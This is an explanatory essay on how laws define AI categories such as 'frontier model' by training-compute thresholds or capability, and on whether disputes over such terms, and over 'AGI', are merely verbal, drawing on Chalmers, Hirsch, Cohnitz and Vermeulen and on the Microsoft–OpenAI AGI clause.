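# Legal definitions of AI categories: compute thresholds, capability criteria, and whether disputes over them are verbal

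## What a legal definition of an AI category does

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) seldom treat every AI system alike. Legislators define a category, such as the "frontier model", the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" or the "autonomous weapon system", and put duties on the people who build, sell or use the systems in it, so the definition determines who has those duties. Some definitions depend on how much computation was used to train a system, and others on what the system can do or how it acts once switched on. Every definition raises the practical question of whether the rule covers the systems that worried the legislators. Some also raise the philosophical question of whether people who argue over a term like "frontier model" disagree about AI or only about the term.

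Two laws can classify the same model differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the main stage of training for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is classified as having systemic risk unless its maker shows otherwise. Under California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" must have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore above the EU threshold but is not a frontier model under California's law.

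The difference has consequences for Meta. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that marketed a model before August 2025, as Meta did, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In California, the maker of a frontier model must publish a transparency report on it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. For models below the threshold, state law only encourages developers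 to report such incidents.

### Words with assigned meanings

Two laws can classify Llama 3.1 405B differently without either being mistaken, because each legislature defines its own term, such as "frontier model" or "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, nonlawyers often miss this because they give each word of a statute its ordinary English meaning, while lawyers write statutes in "a sort of simple code" where a short term replaces a long phrase from the definitions section.

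The legal meaning of a term can differ greatly from its ordinary one. In an analysis of SB 53, staff of the California State Assembly described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems, which is roughly what people in the industry mean. Llama 3.1 405B could fairly be called a frontier model in that sense in July 2024, when Meta's researchers found it comparable in quality to GPT-4, one of the leading models of the time, but it was trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations the statute requires. Conversely, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations will still be a "frontier model" in California ten years from now, unless the legislature changes the number, though by then people would no longer call it that in conversation. The same statute limits "catastrophic risk" to certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than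 a billion dollars' worth of property. An accident with forty victims and little damage falls outside the term, but that doesn't mean the legislators denied it would be a catastrophe.

Ordinary meaning still has one role. The California legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and recommend changes, so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". "Frontier" has its everyday sense in that phrase, and the department is to compare the statutory definition with it.

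In philosophy, a term's *extension* is the set of things it applies to. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is outside the extension of California's "frontier model". Definitions with different wording can have the same extension for a while. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was amended during its passage to require that a model's training cost more than $100 million. Any model above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would already have cost more than that, so the amendment changed the definition but not the extension. As computing got cheaper, however, the two versions would eventually have covered different models.

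### From compute to capability to risk

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, short for floating-point operations, which are operations on the computer's version of decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Operations per second, the usual measure of a chip, would be the car's speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days, but the training compute would be the same.

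Lawmakers use training compute as a measurable *proxy* for risk, much as voting law uses age as a proxy for maturity. Compute is connected to risk only through several steps, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out.

The chain starts with a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions. For a language model, this is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers have measured scaling laws, in which loss falls fairly smoothly and predictably as developers increase training compute, along with data and parameters.

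Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, meaning success at concrete tasks like passing an exam or writing a working program, but this link is less smooth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the tests, since a test that gives no credit for near misses will show a sudden leap even if the underlying skill grew gradually. They may be right, but that doesn't help a regulator much, because the outcome that matters may itself be all-or-nothing, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

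The last link goes from capability to risk. The EU's legislators simply assert it in recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The reasoning is that a more capable model can do more harm if a malicious user exploits it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. But risk doesn't depend on capability alone. Good safeguards can make a strong model fairly safe, and some dangerous models are small. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents.

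Training compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Researchers estimate that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. Over three years that makes four doublings, or a factor of sixteen, so a developer could match a three-year-old 10^26 model with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. Techniques applied after the main training run can add the equivalent of another five- to thirty-fold increase in training compute. The Institute for Law & AI's paper adds that when one proxy is stacked on another, companies may start aiming at the measure. A developer who wants to stay out of a category has a reason to keep the operation count down, whatever the model can do.

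A law could define an AI category by capability, as some partly do, or by risk itself. Both are closer to what matters than training compute is, but they are harder to measure reliably. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and an outsider can check it afterwards. Capabilities can be evaluated only once the model exists, and two competent evaluators may reach different results. Risk is even harder to measure.

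A definition that relies on a proxy, such as training compute, can fail in two ways, sometimes both at once. It is *underinclusive* when it misses cases its drafters wanted to cover. For example, a threshold of 10^26 training operations would miss a small model that is good at designing poisons. A definition is *overinclusive* when it covers cases its drafters did not want to cover, as when a compute test for "general-purpose" models includes a large model that can only transcribe speech.

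How much a misclassification matters depends on the duty the definition triggers. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, the AI company Cohere objected that regulators might focus on models above a threshold that are no riskier than models below it. Cohere builds models and so has an interest in the question, but it is right that a proxy for risk can fail this way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* partly answers the objection by treating the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. If a harmless model crosses the threshold and its developer then has to test it and publish a report, the developer loses some time and money. Under a licensing law, the same error could keep the model off the market. Using the threshold as a filter does not help with dangerous models below it, because they never receive the closer scrutiny.

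### What crossing the line settles

A *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a legal category or duty applies, can play different roles in different laws. It can be a *sufficient* condition, meaning that meeting it is enough, or a *necessary* one, meaning that nothing qualifies without it. For a shape to be a rectangle, for example, being a square is sufficient but not necessary, and having four sides is necessary but not sufficient.

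President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had an interim test for general-purpose models that covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded the rest. The SB 1047 drafts moved away from that test in opposite directions. The May 2024 version guarded against underinclusion by covering models that met either the compute threshold or a capability test, so that it would not miss powerful models trained with less compute. The final version dropped the capability test and required models to meet both the compute threshold and a $100 million cost test, which protected the makers of cheap models from overinclusion.

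| Rule | Model above the number | Model below the number |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim test (10^26) | In | Out |
| California SB 53 (10^26) | In, if trained on broad data for general use | Out |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft (10^26) | In | In, if likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version (10^26) | In, if training also cost over $100 million | Out |
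| EU systemic-risk class (10^25) | In, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | In, if its capabilities or impact are great enough |
| EU guidelines on "general-purpose" (10^23, plus type of output) | Usually in | Usually out |

The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes the European threshold for systemic risk as sufficient but not necessary. It is clearly not necessary, because the Commission can put a model in the class whatever its compute. But "sufficient" needs qualification, because the threshold creates a presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party rebuts it. Article 52, in the European Commission's text, sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may send arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts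 the arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider so. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The burden therefore falls on the company, and Meta has a fairly obvious argument. Recital 111 ties the class to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the most advanced models are now far more capable than they were in July 2024. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this argument.

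### Who writes the definition

A *statutory* definition is one that a legislature enacts. It has democratic authority and courts cannot easily set it aside, but changing it requires another law. A *regulatory* definition is one that a government agency issues under powers a legislature has given it. Agencies have more technical staff than legislatures and can move faster, but they generally cannot override the statutes they work under. Legislators often combine the two by putting a broad definition in the statute and leaving the detailed one to an agency.

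The EU AI Act contains the 10^25 figure, and the Commission can amend it through binding instruments called delegated acts. In California the number is in the statute, and the Department of Technology can only recommend a new one. An agency or a president can write rules quickly, but a successor can also remove them quickly. Biden's executive order told the Department of Commerce to write and regularly update the technical conditions for its reporting duties, and applied a 10^26 test in the meantime. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. A Commerce Department export rule from the same month, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) records, had an adjustable compute threshold for AI models and is also defunct.

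American courts have also made agency definitions easier to attack. A federal energy statute covers "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough under the doctrine of the time, *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge would now decide which side had the better reading, unless Congress had clearly left the question to the agency. If Congress ever uses "frontier model" in a statute without saying who may define it, courts could face a similar dispute over what counts as "frontier".

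*Guidance* is weaker than either kind of definition. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gave 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as the sign of a general-purpose model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also allowed for exceptions above and below its threshold, which is why the threshold in the table is neither necessary nor sufficient. However, it bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them risks a court case. Guidance is also easy to change. The law firm Freshfields noted that the consultation draft of April 2025 had put the figure at 10^22. By July the Commission had raised it tenfold without a vote by any legislature. It explained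 that the smaller models it had used as reference points came from academic and non-profit groups, and so did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

### What to ask of a definition

Any of these definitions raises three questions: what it covers, whether it covers the right things, and whether people who dispute it disagree about anything besides a word. Finding out what a definition covers mostly takes reading and measuring. For Llama 3.1 405B, it took one published figure and two comparisons. Whether a definition covers the right things depends on how reliable the proxies are, which harms the legislators wanted to prevent, and how many mistakes of each kind they would accept.

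Suppose a Meta engineer calls Llama 3.1 405B a frontier model and a Californian lawyer denies it. If the engineer means one of the best models of 2024 and the lawyer means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, both are right, and the argument should stop once each explains the term. Suppose instead that a European official wants safety evaluations for every model of that size and a Californian legislator thinks they would be wasted effort. They disagree about how dangerous such models are or how much caution is justified, and they would still disagree if neither used the word "frontier".

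## What makes a dispute verbal

The engineer and the lawyer who argue over whether Llama 3.1 405B is a frontier model are having a *verbal dispute*, because they agree about the model and disagree only about what "frontier model" means. Philosophers have tried to work out how to recognise such disputes, partly to avoid pointless argument. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives an account that several later writers have built on or attacked, and it opens with an example from William James.

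A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what you mean by "going round". If you mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does. If you mean being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he does not, because the squirrel always keeps the same side towards him. Once the people arguing see the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, because they already agreed on where the man and the squirrel were.

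The same sentence could also start a real dispute. If two people agree that the man circled some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, distinguishing kinds of "going round" won't settle their disagreement. Chalmers therefore applies "verbal" to a particular dispute between particular people, not to a sentence or question in itself.

### Different senses of "verbal"

Under one common definition, a dispute is verbal when the two sides mean different things by the same sentence and each would accept what the other means. Chalmers calls this the *narrow* sense and thinks it leaves out too much. Suppose both people at the tree want to use "go round" the way other English speakers do, and English speakers mean only one thing by it. Then both people mean the same thing, and one of them is wrong. Yet the argument is as pointless as before, because it comes entirely from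 one person's mistake about English.

Chalmers therefore prefers a *broad* sense. A dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, borrows an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American remarks that more than seven billion people live on earth, and a German who speaks English denies it, because the German word "Billion" means a million million. The German has said something false in English, but the two agree about the size of the world's population.

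Legal arguments show why the broad sense is useful. Two lawyers arguing over whether a model is a "frontier model" under California's SB 53 both use the term to mean whatever the statute means, so their dispute isn't verbal in the narrow sense. But if one of them misremembers the threshold as 10^25 operations, the dispute comes entirely from a mistake about a word, and they can settle it by reading the definition.

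Disagreeing about a word's meaning is different from disagreeing about its extension, the set of things it applies to. Chalmers's example is O.J. Simpson, the American football star whom a jury acquitted of murdering his ex-wife. People who disagree about whether Simpson was a murderer disagree about whether the extension of "murderer" includes him, but they may agree about what the word means.

Many disputes are *partly verbal*. Suppose the lawyer and the engineer mean different things by "frontier model", and the lawyer, unlike the engineer, also thinks Llama 3.1 405B was mediocre for its time. After clarifying the term, they would still disagree about how good the model was.

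A verbal dispute can also matter a great deal. Chalmers reserves the phrase *merely verbal* for disputes in which nothing important depends on the word, and he notes that in law something important often does. He writes that whether an act falls under "murder" or a relationship under "marriage" may in some sense be a question about words, but the answer can seriously affect people's lives. Lawyers can agree on every detail of how someone died while the prison sentence still depends on which word applies.

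The meaning of a word can also matter because a contract depends on it. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the man he has paid disagree about what counts as an argument, and that determines whether he got what he paid for. Words with strong associations, such as "torture" and "terrorism", can matter even without a law or a contract, because people judge an act differently once they accept the word for it.

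### Taking the word away

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so asking them for definitions may not reveal whether they are talking past each other. Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need definitions, the *method of elimination*. The parties stop using the disputed word, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a related real dispute they can pursue instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

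One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties still disagree. People arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without using that word, about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is about more than a word. People arguing over whether Pluto is a planet will probably find, without the word "planet", that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can think of, which suggests that their dispute is verbal. If a disagreement remains and it is unclear whether that one is verbal, the parties can ban the doubtful word there too and repeat the test.

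The test depends on what it means for one disagreement to be "part of" another. Roughly, Chalmers counts a smaller disagreement as part of a larger one if reasonable people who settled the smaller one, either way, would then settle the larger one the same way. He excludes disagreements that affect the larger one only through the meaning of a word. For example, people arguing about Pluto might disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way best serves science. Settling that could settle whether to call Pluto a planet, but only by settling what "planet" should mean. By that rule, two legislators who want "frontier model" to cover different models, because they disagree about which companies should publish safety reports, are having a wholly verbal dispute. It isn't merely verbal, though, because the companies' duties depend on it.

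For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a variant that he calls the *subscript gambit*. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your own choices. Chalmers would bar the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. The two philosophers may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, and that is then their real disagreement. If they instead agree that freedom₁ supports a weaker sort of responsibility and that freedom₂ would be more valuable if anyone had it, they were disagreeing only about which ability to call "freedom".

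Some people will reply that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers answers that once they agree about everything else, the only question left is how a community uses the word or what concept people have in mind, which linguists or psychologists can study. Even if a prize depended on whether the man went round the squirrel, the contestants could settle the matter by finding out what "go round" means. *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a later version of the paper, applies the method to Chalmers's own term. Anyone who denies that broadly verbal disputes are verbal may call them "schmerbal" instead, because nothing Chalmers cares about depends on the label.

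The method fails when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in English, people who gave it up could no longer say what they disagreed about in ethics, but their disagreement might still be real. Chalmers thinks this happens only with the most basic concepts.

### A rival test and some objections

Eli Hirsch offers a different criterion, which Chalmers paraphrases. Suppose each party lives in a community where everyone uses words as that party does. The dispute is verbal if the two, interpreting each other correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in his or her own language. This fits the German and the American, since the denial is true in a community that uses "billion" as the German does. It also fits the engineer and the lawyer, since the engineer would speak truly among engineers who call the best models of the day "frontier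 models", and the lawyer would speak truly among Californian lawyers.

Chalmers objects that some pointless disputes don't come from different usage. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false while believing it was true, but one of them says she lied because he carelessly assumed that any false statement is a lie. On reflection he would take it back. He had the ordinary concept of lying and misapplied it, so his statement would still be false in a community of people like him. By Hirsch's criterion this would apparently be a real dispute, though the two agree about everything Sue did. Chalmers still thinks the criterion is a useful rule of thumb when people are relying on their community's usage.

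Cohnitz has two objections to the broad definition itself. First, it requires every speaker to have beliefs, at least unspoken ones, about what words mean, but young children use words well before they seem able to think about meanings. Second, the German and the American both believe that "billion" means billion, so it is hard to say which belief about meaning divides them. Cohnitz would look instead at how each person is disposed to apply the word across possible situations.

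Chalmers has a partial reply, and he also offers a version of his account that needs no beliefs about meaning. On this version, a dispute is verbal if reasonable parties would stop disagreeing about the sentence once they agreed on the word's meaning. Cohnitz thinks this version is closer to the truth. The choice between the two versions matters little when studying a legal dispute, because both philosophers would begin by distinguishing the word's meanings and seeing whether the disagreement goes away.

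Chalmers and Cohnitz differ more over basic concepts. Chalmers imagined Martians who look at two apples on a table and count three objects, because they count the pair as an object too. Humans and Martians could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects", but they might still insist that there really are two, or really three, because each side has its own basic concept of existence. Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other and that Chalmers's method lets them "off the hook too easily". He calls such cases *deep conceptual disagreements*. Chalmers doesn't automatically count such a dispute as real, though. He says that when people have no other words for stating it, they have to find out by some other means whether it is verbal. The problem should seldom arise for a term like "frontier model", which abbreviates a longer phrase that anyone can use in its place.

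In *Words Matter* (2013), Inga Vermeulen makes an objection that applies more directly to law. Suppose one philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another uses it for political violence meant to spread fear in a wider community. They argue about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. By eliminating the word, these two will find that they don't disagree, but they won't learn which meaning people in the wider debate should use, and the next pair will fall into the same confusion. Vermeulen calls this a *vital* verbal dispute, because it raises the question of what the word ought to mean. The remedy is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, revising a word's meaning to suit what people need it for.

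That choice matters partly because it can have practical consequences. Vermeulen notes that doctors may agree that a patient's brain has stopped working and still have to decide about life support, which in practice depends on whether they call the patient "dead". It also matters who is arguing, since someone drafting a law on biodiversity is better placed to influence how the word "biodiversity" is used than a concerned passer-by.

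Vermeulen also finds a fault in the rule for when one disagreement is part of another. When a dispute rests on several disagreements, the parties can settle one and still reasonably disagree about the original sentence. Two officials might agree that a model can help people make poisons and still disagree about whether to regulate it, because they disagree about how good its safeguards are.

Vermeulen and Chalmers disagree less than they seem to. Chalmers accepts that what to count as torture or terrorism may be a serious practical question and, as Vermeulen notes, has sympathy for Carnap's method. They differ mainly about when the discussion can stop. Philosophers who have cleared up a confusion can drop the word and go back to their subject. Legislators can drop the word "frontier" too, but they still have to decide which models their law covers, so Vermeulen's question always remains for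 them.

### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic about arguments over legal definitions could use these ideas to dismiss the lot:

1. A statute stipulates what its terms mean.
2. The people arguing over whether a system falls under a term agree on the facts about the system.
3. So they differ only over a label.
4. Nothing is at stake in a difference over a label.
5. So nothing is at stake in their argument.

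This is a fair description of the engineer and the lawyer. It fits other cases badly, because each of the assumptions can be false.

Legislators stipulate definitions, but they have to do it in ordinary words. California's definition covers models trained on broad data for general use, and "broad" has no precise boundary, just as "small" had none in the case about electric motors. While a bill is still under debate, legislators have no stipulation to appeal to and are arguing over how to use a term. Philosophers call this *metalinguistic negotiation* when people do it by using the term itself.

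The claim that the parties agree on the facts is harder to assess, because it depends on which facts are meant. The parties may well agree on how many operations a company used to train a model, if the company has published the number. But their dispute is only about a label if they also agree on much else, including what the model can do, how likely someone is to misuse it and how much an evaluation would reduce the danger. Regulators and companies often disagree about these things. The sceptic usually has evidence only that they agree on facts like the number of operations, which is not enough to show that the dispute is verbal.

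People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about values. One legislator might accept ten needless evaluations to catch a single dangerous model, while another might not. The sceptic also assumes that a legal category is only a label. Natural kinds, such as chemical elements, are groupings that exist whether or not anyone classifies them. If AI systems fell into natural kinds, legislators could be wrong about a category's boundaries.

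The choice of label can have real consequences, especially in law. Meta's duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether Llama 3.1 405B has "systemic risk". If Meta and the European Commission agreed on every fact about the model and disagreed only about how to read the Act, their dispute would be verbal, but a fine could still depend on it.

Legislators could have imposed the same duties without the term "systemic risk", by writing "any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations" each time. That is a good reason not to care much about the term, but it is no reason to stop arguing about which models the duties should cover, because people can have that argument without it.

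### Two forecasts of AGI

*AGI* (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that matches people at tasks of all kinds, not just particular ones. The term is a good test of the method because well-informed people use it often and mean different things by it.

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

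A month later Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported. Legg had given the 50% figure in December 2025 for what he calls "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Inc. Russia left out the word "minimal", and without it the two announcements suggest that Legg expects AGI sooner than Hassabis does. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg would accept that a system qualified if it passed a broad set of such tasks and teams of people with full access to it searched for months without finding a weak point. "Full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

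To apply the subscript gambit, ban "AGI" and call Legg's minimal version AGI₁ and the full human range AGI₂. The forecasts then look like this:

| | AGI₁: the cognitive tasks most people do | AGI₂: the full range of human cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 65% likely before 2028 | Three to six years after AGI₁ |
| Hassabis | No later than AGI₂ | 2028 or 2029 |

Hassabis's entry for AGI₁ follows from his forecast for AGI₂, since a system that covers the full range can also do the ordinary tasks. The entry is compatible with Legg's figure, so they have no visible disagreement about AGI₁, but they do disagree about AGI₂. If AGI₁ arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval would put AGI₂ between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year later than Hassabis expects it. Legg seemed the more optimistic of the two only because they use "AGI" for different things, and Hassabis is more optimistic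 about AGI₂. However, Legg gave his interval in December 2025, and if he has shortened it since then, their forecasts for AGI₂ may now agree.

The dispute is therefore partly verbal. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a disagreement with Demis Hassabis that is not verbal. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Marcus quoted the definition of AGI that Hassabis had given at Davos in January, all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and wrote that he shared it. He then denied that AGI would arrive this decade, while Hassabis by that time expected it around 2030. Since both men mean the same thing by "AGI", they would still disagree if the word were banned.

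The method also applies to one person's changing views. In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and by the following October he had cut that to two or three. If he meant the same thing by "AGI" throughout, he changed his mind about the pace of progress. He said in February that his definition had never changed, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). But at Davos he had said that an AGI would also need physical skill like an athlete's, and the October reports mention only cognitive abilities. If he has dropped that requirement, part of the change in his forecast is verbal.

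Other arguments about AGI are closer to the squirrel dispute. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI already existed, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the industry was 70 to 80% of the way there. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) explains that Huang meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. Brockman meant the ability to do nearly any intellectual task a person does on a computer, so the two may agree about what current systems can do.

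### A contract that turned on the word

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on what "AGI" meant. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time, because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy.

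Microsoft and OpenAI stipulated a meaning for AGI in their contract, which became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition still left room for dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* pointed out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define and that a system's performance may be hard to measure before companies use it. The chief executives also described AGI very differently. Altman said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't much noticed, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella preferred to look for 10% growth in the world economy.

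The software developer Simon Willison collected the later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information described the following year, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors could receive. This was easier to measure, but it applied the term to a different set of systems. A system could outperform people at most kinds of work and still fail the test because competition kept its maker's profits down.

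In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would continue paying Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue until the panel did so. Under the same agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but did not restate it (OpenAI, 2026).

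Two months later they stopped relying on the word. Under the agreement Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, The Irish Times, 2026).

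Insurers had made a similar change. Reuters describes a five-year legal fight over catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters, following a hurricane in 2008. The industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Wind speed is only a proxy for damage, as training compute is for risk, and a storm can do severe damage a few miles from the instrument. OpenAI and Microsoft went further and removed the trigger altogether. They still had to negotiate how much each would get and for how long, but they could set those terms in dollars and dates, and the payments will end on the same schedule whatever OpenAI has built by then.

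## Definitions by training compute

Some legislators define AI categories by training compute so that nobody has to decide how advanced a model must be to count as "frontier". OpenAI and Microsoft similarly ended their argument about AGI by fixing their terms in dollars and dates, which both companies can count. But legislators still have to decide which kinds of model the threshold covers, what follows when a model exceeds it, and which operations count toward the total. American and European legislators have answered these questions differently.

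### The American wording

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A *foundation model* must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would therefore not be a frontier model, even if it were trained with 10^27 operations.

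Biden's revoked executive order used the figure of 10^26, and New York and Illinois have since adopted it with California's wording. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models whose computing also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dropped the cost test and copied California's definition almost word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

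The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because companies with the most advanced models will want to offer those models in all three states. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make the standard national by law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives the same 10^26 threshold and names all three state laws as targets of a clause that limits what states can require of developers.

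The four texts differ more in how they define the *developer*, who has to carry out the duties. California and New York cover anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through training might not be one yet, but the company training it is already a frontier developer because it intends to use that much compute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not mention intention. It covers a person who trains a frontier model, or starts to, "using computing power that meets" the specification. A court would probably apply this to a company that has just started a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations, but the company could argue that it has no frontier model until the count passes 10^26.

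### What happens above the number

| Text | Models it applies to | Number | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Foundation models | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Foundation models | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Foundation models | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Foundation models in interstate or foreign commerce | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |
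| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | General-purpose models | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities |
| European Commission guidelines | Models that generate language, or images or video from text | 10^23 | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose, unless its abilities are narrow |

In the American texts, the number settles the matter once it is clear that something is a foundation model. If *C* is a model's training compute, the definition has this form:

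frontier model = foundation model with *C* > 10^26

Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its developer can show that it performs poorly. A regulator cannot add a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations to the category, however capable it is.

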